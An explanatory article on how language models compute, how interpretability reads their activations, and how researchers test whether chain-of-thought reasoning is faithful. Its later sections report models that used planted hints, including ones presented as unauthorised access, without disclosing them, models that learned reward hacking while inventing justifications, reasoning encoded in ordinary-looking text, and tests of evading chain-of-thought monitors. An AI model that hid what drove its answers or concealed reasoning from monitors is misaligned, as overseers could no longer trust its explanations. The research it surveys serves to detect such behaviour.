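# What looking inside an AI model shows about how it reasons

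## What a language model computes and what it writes

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. The calculation is done by a neural network, which is a very long series of multiplications and additions. The constants in it come from training on large amounts of text rather than from programmers' choices.

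Someone who wants to know how a language model reached an answer can read the intermediate steps that many models write out first, or study the numbers the network computes as it produces each word. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what those numbers do. The written steps and the numbers are different things, and following one short prompt through a model shows how they connect.

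### One prompt, one token

Given the prompt "The currency of the country whose capital is Lima is the", a language model's software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word is one token, this prompt has eleven. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, a step that researchers call embedding. All later steps alter those eleven vectors.

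The alterations happen in successive layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The overall design is the decoder-only transformer, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, though OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its recent models.

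Most researchers now picture the inside of a transformer the way Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew it. The vector at each position is a running total, the residual stream. A layer reads the total, computes something from it and adds the result back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ does this:

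$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. Because every step is an addition, the final vector equals the original embedding plus the sum of the layers' contributions. It therefore makes sense to ask how much one component contributed.

The first term, attention, moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a query vector, plus a key and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the residual stream. In the Lima prompt, a head at the final "the" might put most of its weight on "Lima" and carry information about the city forward.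 Attention only reaches backwards, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the prediction is made from that position.

The second term, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It expands the vector, often to four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (such as setting negative numbers to zero) and projects the result back to the original length. According to Barez and colleagues, attention roughly serves to move information between positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. If that holds here, the step from Lima to Peru happens largely in MLPs.

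After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software uses them to draw a token at random (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The right token here is "sol", but the draw can produce another. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass.

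The word "Peru" appears nowhere in the prompt or the output. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on two-step questions like this one. In some, early layers worked out the linking entity and later layers used it to find the answer. In others, the model skipped the link and relied on a direct association between the first item and the last, which can produce the same answer.

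### Weights, activations and directions

The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Explaining how a model reached a given answer mostly means studying its activations. For the Lima prompt, a model of Gaperon's size produces about 1.4 million activations in the residual stream alone (11 positions × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers), not counting those inside the attention heads and MLPs.

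Reading them one at a time does not get far. In the residual stream the individual axes have no special status: Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across all 4,096 numbers, and the working assumption is that many concepts correspond to one. On this view an activation $h$ is approximately a sum

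$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where each $\phi_i$ is the direction for some concept and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. Projecting $h$ onto the "Peru" direction, if there is one, gives an estimate of how much Peru there is in the activation. Models may well hold more concepts than they have dimensions, in which case the directions overlap and the job of separating them becomes harder.

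How far to trust this assumption is unsettled. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts are directions in a model's activations, from a strong one, in which all of them are. The weak version is well supported: simple classifiers can read many concepts off activations, and adding a direction often shifts behaviour in the expected way. The strong version is harder to defend because some concepts take curved or multi-dimensional shapes, or exist only in how several parts interact. Even a direction that works may be only one of several representations of a concept. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single direction that pushes models towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that models may also represent refusal in other ways.

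The phrase "shifts behaviour" in that evidence refers to an intervention, a change that a researcher makes to an activation in the middle of a forward pass. There are three basic kinds. Ablation deletes something, for instance by subtracting the "Peru" direction from the residual stream or setting the output of an attention head to zero. Steering adds something, such as a multiple of a "Japan" direction. The third kind, usually called patching, replaces an activation with one from another run. The researcher runs a second prompt with "Tokyo" in place of "Lima", saves the activation at some layer and position, and pastes it into the Lima run. If the answer changes from "sol" to "yen", that activation carried information that decided the answer. Without an intervention, the researcher has only a correlation. The activation contains information about Peru, but the rest of the network may not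 use it.

### The chain of thought

A forward pass yields one token. To write more, the software attaches the token to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the loop in one line:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Here $S_k$ is the text so far, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model (including the random draw), and $\oplus$ means "attach to the end". The chain of thought is the part of the text after the question and before the final answer. Users first prompted models to produce it with instructions such as "let's think step by step", and developers now train reasoning models to produce it at length. The model generates it the same way as the rest of its output, with one forward pass per token.

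Writing out steps helps because a single pass goes through a limited number of layers. At layer 10, an attention head can read what the first nine layers computed at earlier positions, but nothing from layer 30. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the written token. Long step-by-step calculations therefore have to pass through the text at some point.

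In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate a limit on the longest chain of elementary operations, each depending on the one before it, that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the chain is at most $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ operations long, where $T$ is the length of the input in tokens, so doubling the input adds eight operations. The figure for the largest Gemma 3 is 11,662 at full input length. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication, so these figures can't be converted into a number of "thoughts". They do show that a longer prompt adds a lot of parallel computation but almost no sequential computation, whereas writing a thousand tokens adds a thousand more passes through the model, one after another.

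The chain of thought is both the model's output and its input. Levy and colleagues compare it to a whiteboard in a room where the occupant loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word before each reset. The occupant will write down what they need for the next round and leave out most of what happened in the current one. Modern systems cache some activations from earlier passes to save time, but the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens.

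Their arithmetic example shows the gap between what a program computes and what it writes. The Catalan numbers run 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each after the first comes from multiplying earlier ones and adding the products. To get 42, a program computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes each number as it goes needs the 14 on the page to reach 42, so the 14 is a real intermediate result. But the program doesn't write down the multiplications and additions. It would also work just as well if it added ten to every number it wrote (11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52) and subtracted ten when reading them back, but a human reader would get the wrong numbers.

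Levy and colleagues present that last case as a possibility. Korbak and colleagues expect models to use words roughly as people do, because models learned those words by predicting human text. The experiments that Pan and colleagues collect provide evidence on both sides. Some models have attention heads that attend to "Step 4" in order to write "Step 5", as one would expect if the text serves as memory with its ordinary meaning. But models have also solved some reasoning tasks while writing only rows of dots, so the extra passes through the model must have helped, rather than the meaning of the text. The text probably carries its ordinary meaning much of the time, but there is no guarantee that it does in a given case.

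### Designs that compute more between words

How much a model can compute without writing it down depends on its architecture, and architectures are changing. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new technique, recurrent depth, that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, sends its activations through the same block of layers more than once before it produces a token (Raschka 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*). OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). He also said that the depth of the company's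 current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's (quoted in Sheffield, Westover and colleagues 2026, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*). If so, Astra still has to write down intermediate steps to do long calculations. Sheffield and colleagues worry more about designs that would pass unreadable vectors from token to token across an entire text, which would largely remove that need.

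Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block over many steps, instead of writing one token at a time. Each step passes vectors as well as tokens to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate that its unreadable stretches of computation are up to 28.6 times as long as the corresponding ordinary model's if the vectors count as unreadable, and 1.1 times as long if they count as readable. They favour the second figure because they could reduce each vector to a few likely tokens without hurting performance.

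A model's depth limits how much sequential computation it can do without writing, but it can learn to do more useful work within that limit. Recent frontier models have become better at answering without a chain of thought, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that this already casts doubt on the future of monitoring that text.

### Two kinds of transparency

People use "reasoning" both for the text a model writes before its answer and for the computation that produces each token, including the tokens of that text. Pan and colleagues call the text explicit reasoning and the computation implicit reasoning. The text necessarily carries much less information than the computation. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector Gaperon uses to choose it has 4,096 numbers.

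Transparency of reasoning steps means being able to read the steps a model writes on the way to an answer, while transparency of computation means being able to inspect the internal numbers and operations that produce its words. Both kinds can be divided further, for example into understanding a single snapshot and reconstructing the whole process. Users of a commercial chatbot may be able to read some of its reasoning steps, but they normally can't inspect its computation because the company doesn't release the activations, the numbers the model computes internally.

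Anyone can inspect an open model completely. They can download all of the roughly 27 billion weights of the largest Gemma 3, run it on the Lima prompt and record every activation. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. Yet Barez and colleagues write of neural networks in general that "we do not understand how they work". Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the weights without producing an explanation of what any of them does. Elhage and colleagues compare working out what a model does to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. They began with toy models of at most two layers and no MLPs, because they had had much less success understanding MLPs.

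The full record of the Lima run contains everything that led to "sol", but it has no label showing whether the model went through Peru or straight from Lima to the currency. To find out, a researcher has to guess where "Peru" would be and then intervene there.

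## Deciding what the inspection is meant to show

Suppose the intervention on the Lima run works, and swapping "Peru" for "Japan" changes the answer to "yen". The researcher now knows that the model went through Peru. They still don't know how the model gets from a country to its currency, whether it would do the same for Bolivia, or whether it would mention Peru if a user asked it to explain itself. "How did it reason?" covers at least five questions:

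1. Which information did the model use?
2. What procedure did it apply?
3. Is the procedure general, or does it only work on cases like this one?
4. If the model stated a reason, was that what produced the answer?
5. Is the reason a good one?

Each question needs different evidence, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models "interpretable" without agreeing on what the word meant, and argued that anyone who makes this claim should first define the term. Most of the useful distinctions apply to any computer program, so a very simple one is a good place to try them out.

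### A program that sorts a waiting list

A clinic's software might list patients with the longest wait first. If four patients have waited 3, 8, 1 and 5 days, it prints 8, 5, 3, 1 under the heading "Sorted by waiting time".

The list is correct, but the software may not have used the waiting times to produce it. If the clinic numbers patients as they register, sorting by registration number gives the same order. Staff can check by changing one patient's waiting time in the records but not their registration number. If the patient's place in the list doesn't change, the software doesn't use waiting times. Patching an activation works by the same logic.

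In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) retells a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. The friendly tanks all happened to be photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to classify the weather instead.

Knowing what information the software uses doesn't tell us which procedure it follows. Insertion sort takes the patients one at a time and slots each into place among those it has already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half, and combines them by repeatedly taking whichever of the two front patients has waited longer. On the clinic's four patients, both methods make five comparisons and return the same list. But given 1,024 patients in exactly the wrong order, insertion sort makes 523,776 comparisons and a standard merge sort makes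 5,120, so someone could tell which method the clinic has by timing the software, without looking inside it.

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) relied on evidence of this kind. Experiments on human perception convinced him that the brain doesn't use the first algorithm he and Tomaso Poggio proposed for matching the images from the two eyes. He pointed out that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways near their limits.

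A correct list doesn't show that the procedure is general, either. The software could hold stored answers for a few hundred common lists and fail on any other. In their survey, Barez and colleagues note that two neural networks can likewise behave identically on a test even when one relies on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts.

### Levels of explanation

Marr separated three levels at which one can explain any machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level, computational theory, covers what the machine does and why that is the right thing to do. A cash register adds, and Marr derived addition from what shoppers expect: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. The middle level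 covers representation and algorithm. The register might store prices as decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical device, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same, as when a child adds the prices with a pencil.

For the clinic, the top level is the rule that patients are ordered by longest wait first, along with the clinic's reason for wanting that rule. Insertion sort is at the middle level, and the processor is at the bottom. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so an explanation at one leaves a lot open at the others. Marr thought that trying to understand perception from neurons alone was "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". Similarly, a record of the processor's activity won't show whether longest-first is a fair rule when some patients need care more urgently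 than others.

Which level matters depends partly on who is asking. Zednik applies Marr's scheme to a bank's loan-risk software. A teller needs to know what to enter and what comes out, while an engineer who has to change the software needs to know how it works inside. A regulator needs to know whether the software treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. The useful explanation for the regulator therefore describes applicants and their circumstances rather than the network's internal variables.

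### The algorithm, the code and the run

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) divides knowledge of a program differently. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the program follows. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened in one execution, including the hardware and the input data. Creel compares functional transparency to Marr's middle level and run transparency to his bottom one. The code falls somewhere between the two. An earlier paper by Marr, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had a fourth level at roughly that point, for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

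An observer can have access to any one of the three without the others. Suppose the clinic's supplier documents the algorithm (insertion sort on days waited) but keeps the source code secret. Staff can predict that the software will slow down badly on long lists, but they can't check the code for mistakes.

Now suppose the supplier publishes the code, but it contains ten years of patches for problems such as duplicate patient records and cancelled appointments. An engineer might understand what each part does and how the parts connect, but still be unable to state the rule that determines the final order. Creel describes a similar problem in climate models, where programmers add local fixes that have no theoretical motivation and may change which algorithm the whole model follows.

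Staff might instead have only a log of every comparison the software made in one morning's run. If two patients were waiting, the log contains a single comparison, which both insertion sort and merge sort would have made.

But a log can also reveal problems that aren't visible in the algorithm or the code. Suppose the waiting times start arriving as text instead of numbers. Many programming languages compare text character by character, so "2" ranks above "10", and a patient who has waited ten days is listed below one who has waited two. The algorithm is still insertion sort, the code is unchanged, and the software passes every test in which no one has waited more than nine days. Creel's own examples include balloon-borne telescopes, where cosmic rays flip stored bits and corrupt the data.

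With an open language model, an observer can see everything that happens during a run. The code that multiplies the matrices is also public, but it explains very little, since the same code could run a model with different weights that does something else. The observer still lacks functional transparency, which is an understanding of how the algorithm the network has learned produces the result. Creel points out that someone could trace every neuron's response through a network without gaining that understanding.

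### How much a person can follow

Lipton's three kinds of transparency concern how much of a model people can understand. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Anyone could do this for the clinic's four patients. Calculating a single token for the largest Gemma 3 would take more than 800 years at one multiplication per second. Size matters more here than the type of model, and Lipton notes that a compact neural network can be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree.

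Creel objects that following one case isn't enough to make a whole program transparent. If an input immediately triggers an error message, anyone can follow that path but may still not understand the rest of the program. The objection also applies to language models, where a finding often concerns a single prompt. Explaining why a model answered "sol" is worthwhile, but it covers less than explaining how the model answers questions about currencies.

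A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The clinic's software qualifies if an engineer can explain every variable and every line. Lipton warns that intuitive labels can mislead even in simple statistical models. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The same caution applies when a researcher labels a direction in a language model "Peru".

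Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, is about the learning algorithm. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for deep networks. The clinic's software has no learning algorithm, so the term doesn't apply to it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton but uses the term differently, for models whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. An open language model arguably meets that definition, though it doesn't meet Lipton's.

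### Variables and algorithms

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a simpler distinction in his part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. He separates methods that find variables, the pieces of information a model stores partway through a computation, from methods that find the algorithms that compute those variables. He was commenting on a new lens, a method that turns activations into ranked lists of words, and he firmly classes it as a tool for finding variables.

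His example is (3 + 4) × 2. The natural way to reach 14 is to compute 7 first, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. If a researcher finds a 7 in the activations, changes it to an 8 and gets the answer 16, the model used the 7. This result is also evidence against some other procedures, such as doubling both numbers first and adding 6 to 8. But the researcher still can't tell whether the model used a general method for addition or had memorised that 3 + 4 = 7.

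Finding a variable without intervening on it shows even less. Nanda describes a model reading "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model looks up basketball along with other facts, such as Chicago, because the words that determine which fact is needed come later. A researcher who inspects the activations at that point may find "Chicago", though the answer probably doesn't depend on it.

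### Judging a stated reason

The heading "Sorted by waiting time" is an explanation of the clinic's list, and it can be good or bad in several ways.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually led to the answer. For example, if software sorts a list by registration number but the heading gives a different sorting rule, the heading is unfaithful, even if the list is in the right order.

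Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to the person reading it. The heading is plausible whether or not it's true, because anyone would expect waiting time. Training can make explanations plausible without making them faithful. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model, trained to imitate human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. The second model's explanations may sound right but misdescribe how the first model chose.

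An explanation is complete if it includes everything that made a difference to the answer. If the software sorts by waiting time but also moves children to the front, a heading that mentions only waiting time is faithful but incomplete.

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or catch a particular behaviour from a model's written reasoning, whether or not the text is complete. If the clinic's software printed "moved to front" beside each child's name, staff would notice the practice, however little else the printout explained. A related measure in the survey by Barez and colleagues, explanation utility, compares how often people predict a model's behaviour correctly with and without an explanation:

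$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

One could score monitorability the same way, by giving observers the chain of thought and asking them to predict or detect one specific behaviour.

Not everyone uses these words in the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, an earlier paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues, defines a faithful chain of thought more strictly: its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must disclose all the relevant causes. This merges the fifth question with the fourth. It seems better to keep soundness separate, because otherwise a model that accurately reports a bad reason would count as unfaithful, which makes it hard to say what went wrong. "Complete" is ambiguous too. In the later survey, it can describe how much of a behaviour a set of internal components accounts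 for.

An example from the earlier paper shows how one of the properties can be present without another. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the answer is 30 cm. The prompt also contains a false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm. The model applies Pythagoras' theorem correctly, writes 32 in the last line and never mentions the hint.

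This explanation is plausible to a reader who doesn't redo the sum. It is unfaithful because the 32 came from the hint, not from adding the sides, and incomplete because it omits the hint. A reader who redoes the sum will catch the mistake but won't learn what caused it. So the text is fairly good for monitoring arithmetic errors but useless for monitoring reliance on hints. The example is hypothetical, but models do behave this way. In tests that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, acknowledged a planted answer only about a quarter of the time.

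If the model had written that it was taking the total from the prompt, its explanation would have been faithful, and anyone watching for reliance on hints would have caught it. The explanation would still have been incomplete, because it left out why the hint overrode the addition, and it would have given a bad reason for the answer.

The opposite can also happen. In another of the paper's examples, a model calculates the third side as 16 cm, then uses 13 cm in the final sum without comment and gets the right perimeter. The written steps would have given 33 cm, so the text leaves out the computation that corrected the error.

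An explanation can be faithful and complete even when the model's reason for a prediction is bad. Lipton recalls a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed less care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. Inspecting the model can show that it lowers the risk score for asthma, but seeing why that's dangerous takes some knowledge of how hospitals treat these patients.

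### Matching the question to the evidence

Barez and colleagues note in their survey that detailed work on a model's internals takes far more computing and researcher time than running test prompts, so it helps to settle the question before choosing a method. Monitorability is a sixth question, because someone who only needs to catch a certain behaviour may not need an answer to any of the other five.

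| Question | Evidence that could answer it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Which information did the model use? | The answer changes when a researcher changes that information, in the prompt or in the activations, and holds the rest fixed | The information is present in the activations |
| What procedure did it apply? | A step-by-step account of the computation that correctly predicts the effect of altering each step | Correct answers, or a list of the variables involved |
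| Is the procedure general? | Correct answers on unfamiliar kinds of input, with the same internal steps behind them | A full explanation of one answer |
| Was the stated reason the operative one? | Changing the stated factor changes the answer, and changing suspected unstated factors does not | A convincing explanation |
| Is the reason a good one? | Knowledge of the subject and of how people will use the answer | Any measurement of the model alone |
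| Can an observer catch a given behaviour from the text? | Observers detect or predict that behaviour more reliably with the text than without it | A faithful account of some other part of the reasoning |

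## Testing the written reasoning from outside

People who can't inspect a model's activations can still experiment on it. They can change the prompt and see whether the answer and the written reasoning change too. If they control the model's output, as anyone running an open model does, they can also edit the reasoning partway through and have the model continue from there. Both kinds of experiment test whether a model's stated reason is what produced its answer.

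### Planting a hint

A hint test starts with an ordinary question. The tester records the model's answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option always came in the same position, such as B, and found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often kept picking the option in that position. Barez and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering, and when the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models argued for that answer in detail.

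In April 2025 Anthropic ran a larger version on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or fake metadata containing an answer. Others were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, along with the answer and a choice of whether to use it. Some hints gave the right answer and others a deliberately wrong one.

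When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out for brevity. They also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

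Anthropic then tried to raise the rate by training Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, where it would have to rely more on its written steps. The training rewarded correct answers, regardless of how Claude described its reasoning. Disclosure at first rose from its starting rate by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rates then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

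The last experiment tested reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the intended task. Anthropic planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded models for choosing those answers. The models learned to follow the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. Often they made up a justification instead. In Anthropic's example, a medical question asks what increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

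These conditions were artificial. Real questions seldom include the answer, and Anthropic tested only multiple-choice questions that the models could answer without writing out any steps.

### Twelve models and two ways of scoring

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models from nine developers, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model's answer changed and the new answer was the hinted one. The score is then

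$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

The five hints that consisted of added text influenced 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained almost none of the difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters (weights) had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

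How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a hint from an unauthorised source 79.4% of the time, but only 35.5% of the time when the hint was a false reminder that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. An experiment by Cornish and Rogers, which Young summarises, found an even wider gap. On 445 logic puzzles, R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A high acknowledgement rate for one kind of hint is therefore poor evidence about the rate for another.

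R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests the score was higher because the new hints were more explicit, R1 may have changed, and the scoring was more generous.

In Young's study, the measured faithfulness rate depended on the scoring method. The main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method began with a keyword search and counted any match, such as a reference to what the professor believes, as an acknowledgement. For hints from a professor, the faithfulness rate was 53.9% under the first method and 97.3% under the second. The difference probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor, appears to work the problem out independently, and arrives at the professor's answer anyway. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on the definition,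 so a faithfulness rate means little without the scoring rule.

The results also depend on which text the scorer reads. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, though final answers may leave out most of the reasoning simply because they are much shorter. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

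One weakness of the method is that any change to a prompt can change an uncertain model's answer, and the new answer will sometimes match the hint by chance. In those cases the model didn't use the hint, so its written reasoning needn't mention it. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by repeating the original question several times or by replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence.

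### Editing the reasoning

Hint tests check whether the written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning itself has any effect on the answer, by altering the chains of thought of Claude models and checking whether the answers changed.

Suppose a model has to work out the total price of four pens at £3 each and two notebooks at £5 each. It writes: "Four pens cost 12. Two notebooks cost 10. 12 + 10 = 22."

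To truncate the reasoning, the tester deletes everything after "Four pens cost 12" and makes the model answer immediately. If it still answers 22, it didn't need to write the rest. If it gives the same answer with no written steps, the whole chain was unnecessary for this problem. The chain could still be accurate, since the model may have done the same multiplications and addition within a forward pass. If the answer changes, the missing text helped produce the original answer, either through its content or because writing it gave the model more passes in which to compute.

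Inserting a mistake tests whether the model uses a particular step. The tester changes the 12 to 14 and lets the model continue. An answer of 24 means that the model used the changed number. An answer of 22 is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the step or noticed the error and corrected it. Sometimes the continuation shows that the model noticed ("wait, four pens cost 12"), but models also correct errors without mentioning them. Barez and colleagues include a similar test in their definition of a good justification. Under their definition, a statement is irrelevant to the conclusion if replacing it with its opposite leaves the conclusion unchanged.

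Paraphrasing changes the words but keeps the meaning. The tester might replace the first step with "The pens come to twelve pounds in total". If the model does just as well, it didn't depend on the exact wording. If it does worse, the original words may have carried information that a human reader would miss. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can, in principle, encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary. But paraphrasing can't catch every code. The imaginary program that adds ten to each number it writes would pass, because a careful paraphrase keeps the numbers.

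The filler test replaces the reasoning with meaningless text of the same length, such as a row of dots. The tester compares accuracy with the real reasoning, with the dots, and with neither. If the dots help as much as the reasoning does, the benefit came from the extra passes through the model. If the dots don't help at all, the benefit came from the content of the reasoning. The dot experiments mentioned earlier show that filler does help on some tasks.

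According to Young, Lanham and colleagues found that how much the written reasoning influenced the answer varied substantially from task to task. A model may depend on its written steps for long arithmetic but not for general knowledge questions, so one overall score can mislead. Anyone relying on these tests should run them on the kind of task they care about.

For some problems, developers can design a system so that the answer depends on the written reasoning. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into a program, which ordinary software then ran to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the answer was reached, because running it produces the answer. But this doesn't explain why the model chose that program, and many questions can't be turned into a program.

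### Unfaithful text can still be informative

Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The hint tests are good evidence that it isn't sufficient, because readers of those chains of thought would have come away with a convincing but wrong idea of why the model chose its answer. It isn't necessary either, if researchers can establish the causes of an answer by intervening on the model's internals.

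The paper criticizes the common practice of presenting chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought did this. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), where mistakes can be dangerous. The paper supports using written reasoning to communicate, but calls for causal checks before anyone treats it as an explanation.

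Researchers who work on monitoring have replied that an observer can learn a lot from text that isn't fully faithful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that safety work may not require a model to report every step. It prefers to think of the chain of thought as a scratchpad that models use for tasks involving memory or planning, rather than as a story about their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues make a related argument based on the models' architecture, which requires long sequential calculations to pass through the text. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) argues that models have trouble hiding from a monitor when they need to write out their reasoning to complete a task.

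Hint tests may examine the written reasoning where it is least informative. A model given the answer in a hint only needs to copy a letter, which it can do without writing out any reasoning. Planning a complicated fraud would take many steps, and some of them would probably have to appear in the text. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in its discussion of the 2025 results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, describes a more direct test. OpenAI gave Astra programming work and asked it to secretly solve an unrelated maths problem at the same time. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected the hidden work. The monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant maths, which made detection easier than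 it would be in practice. Still, the result fits the claim that a model can't easily conceal reasoning it needs to write down.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want to know why a model gave an answer, while METR and Korbak want to know whether an observer would notice dangerous behaviour. A chain of thought can fail to explain an answer and still let an observer notice dangerous behaviour. How long that remains true depends on how much models can do without writing out their reasoning.

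### Answering without written steps

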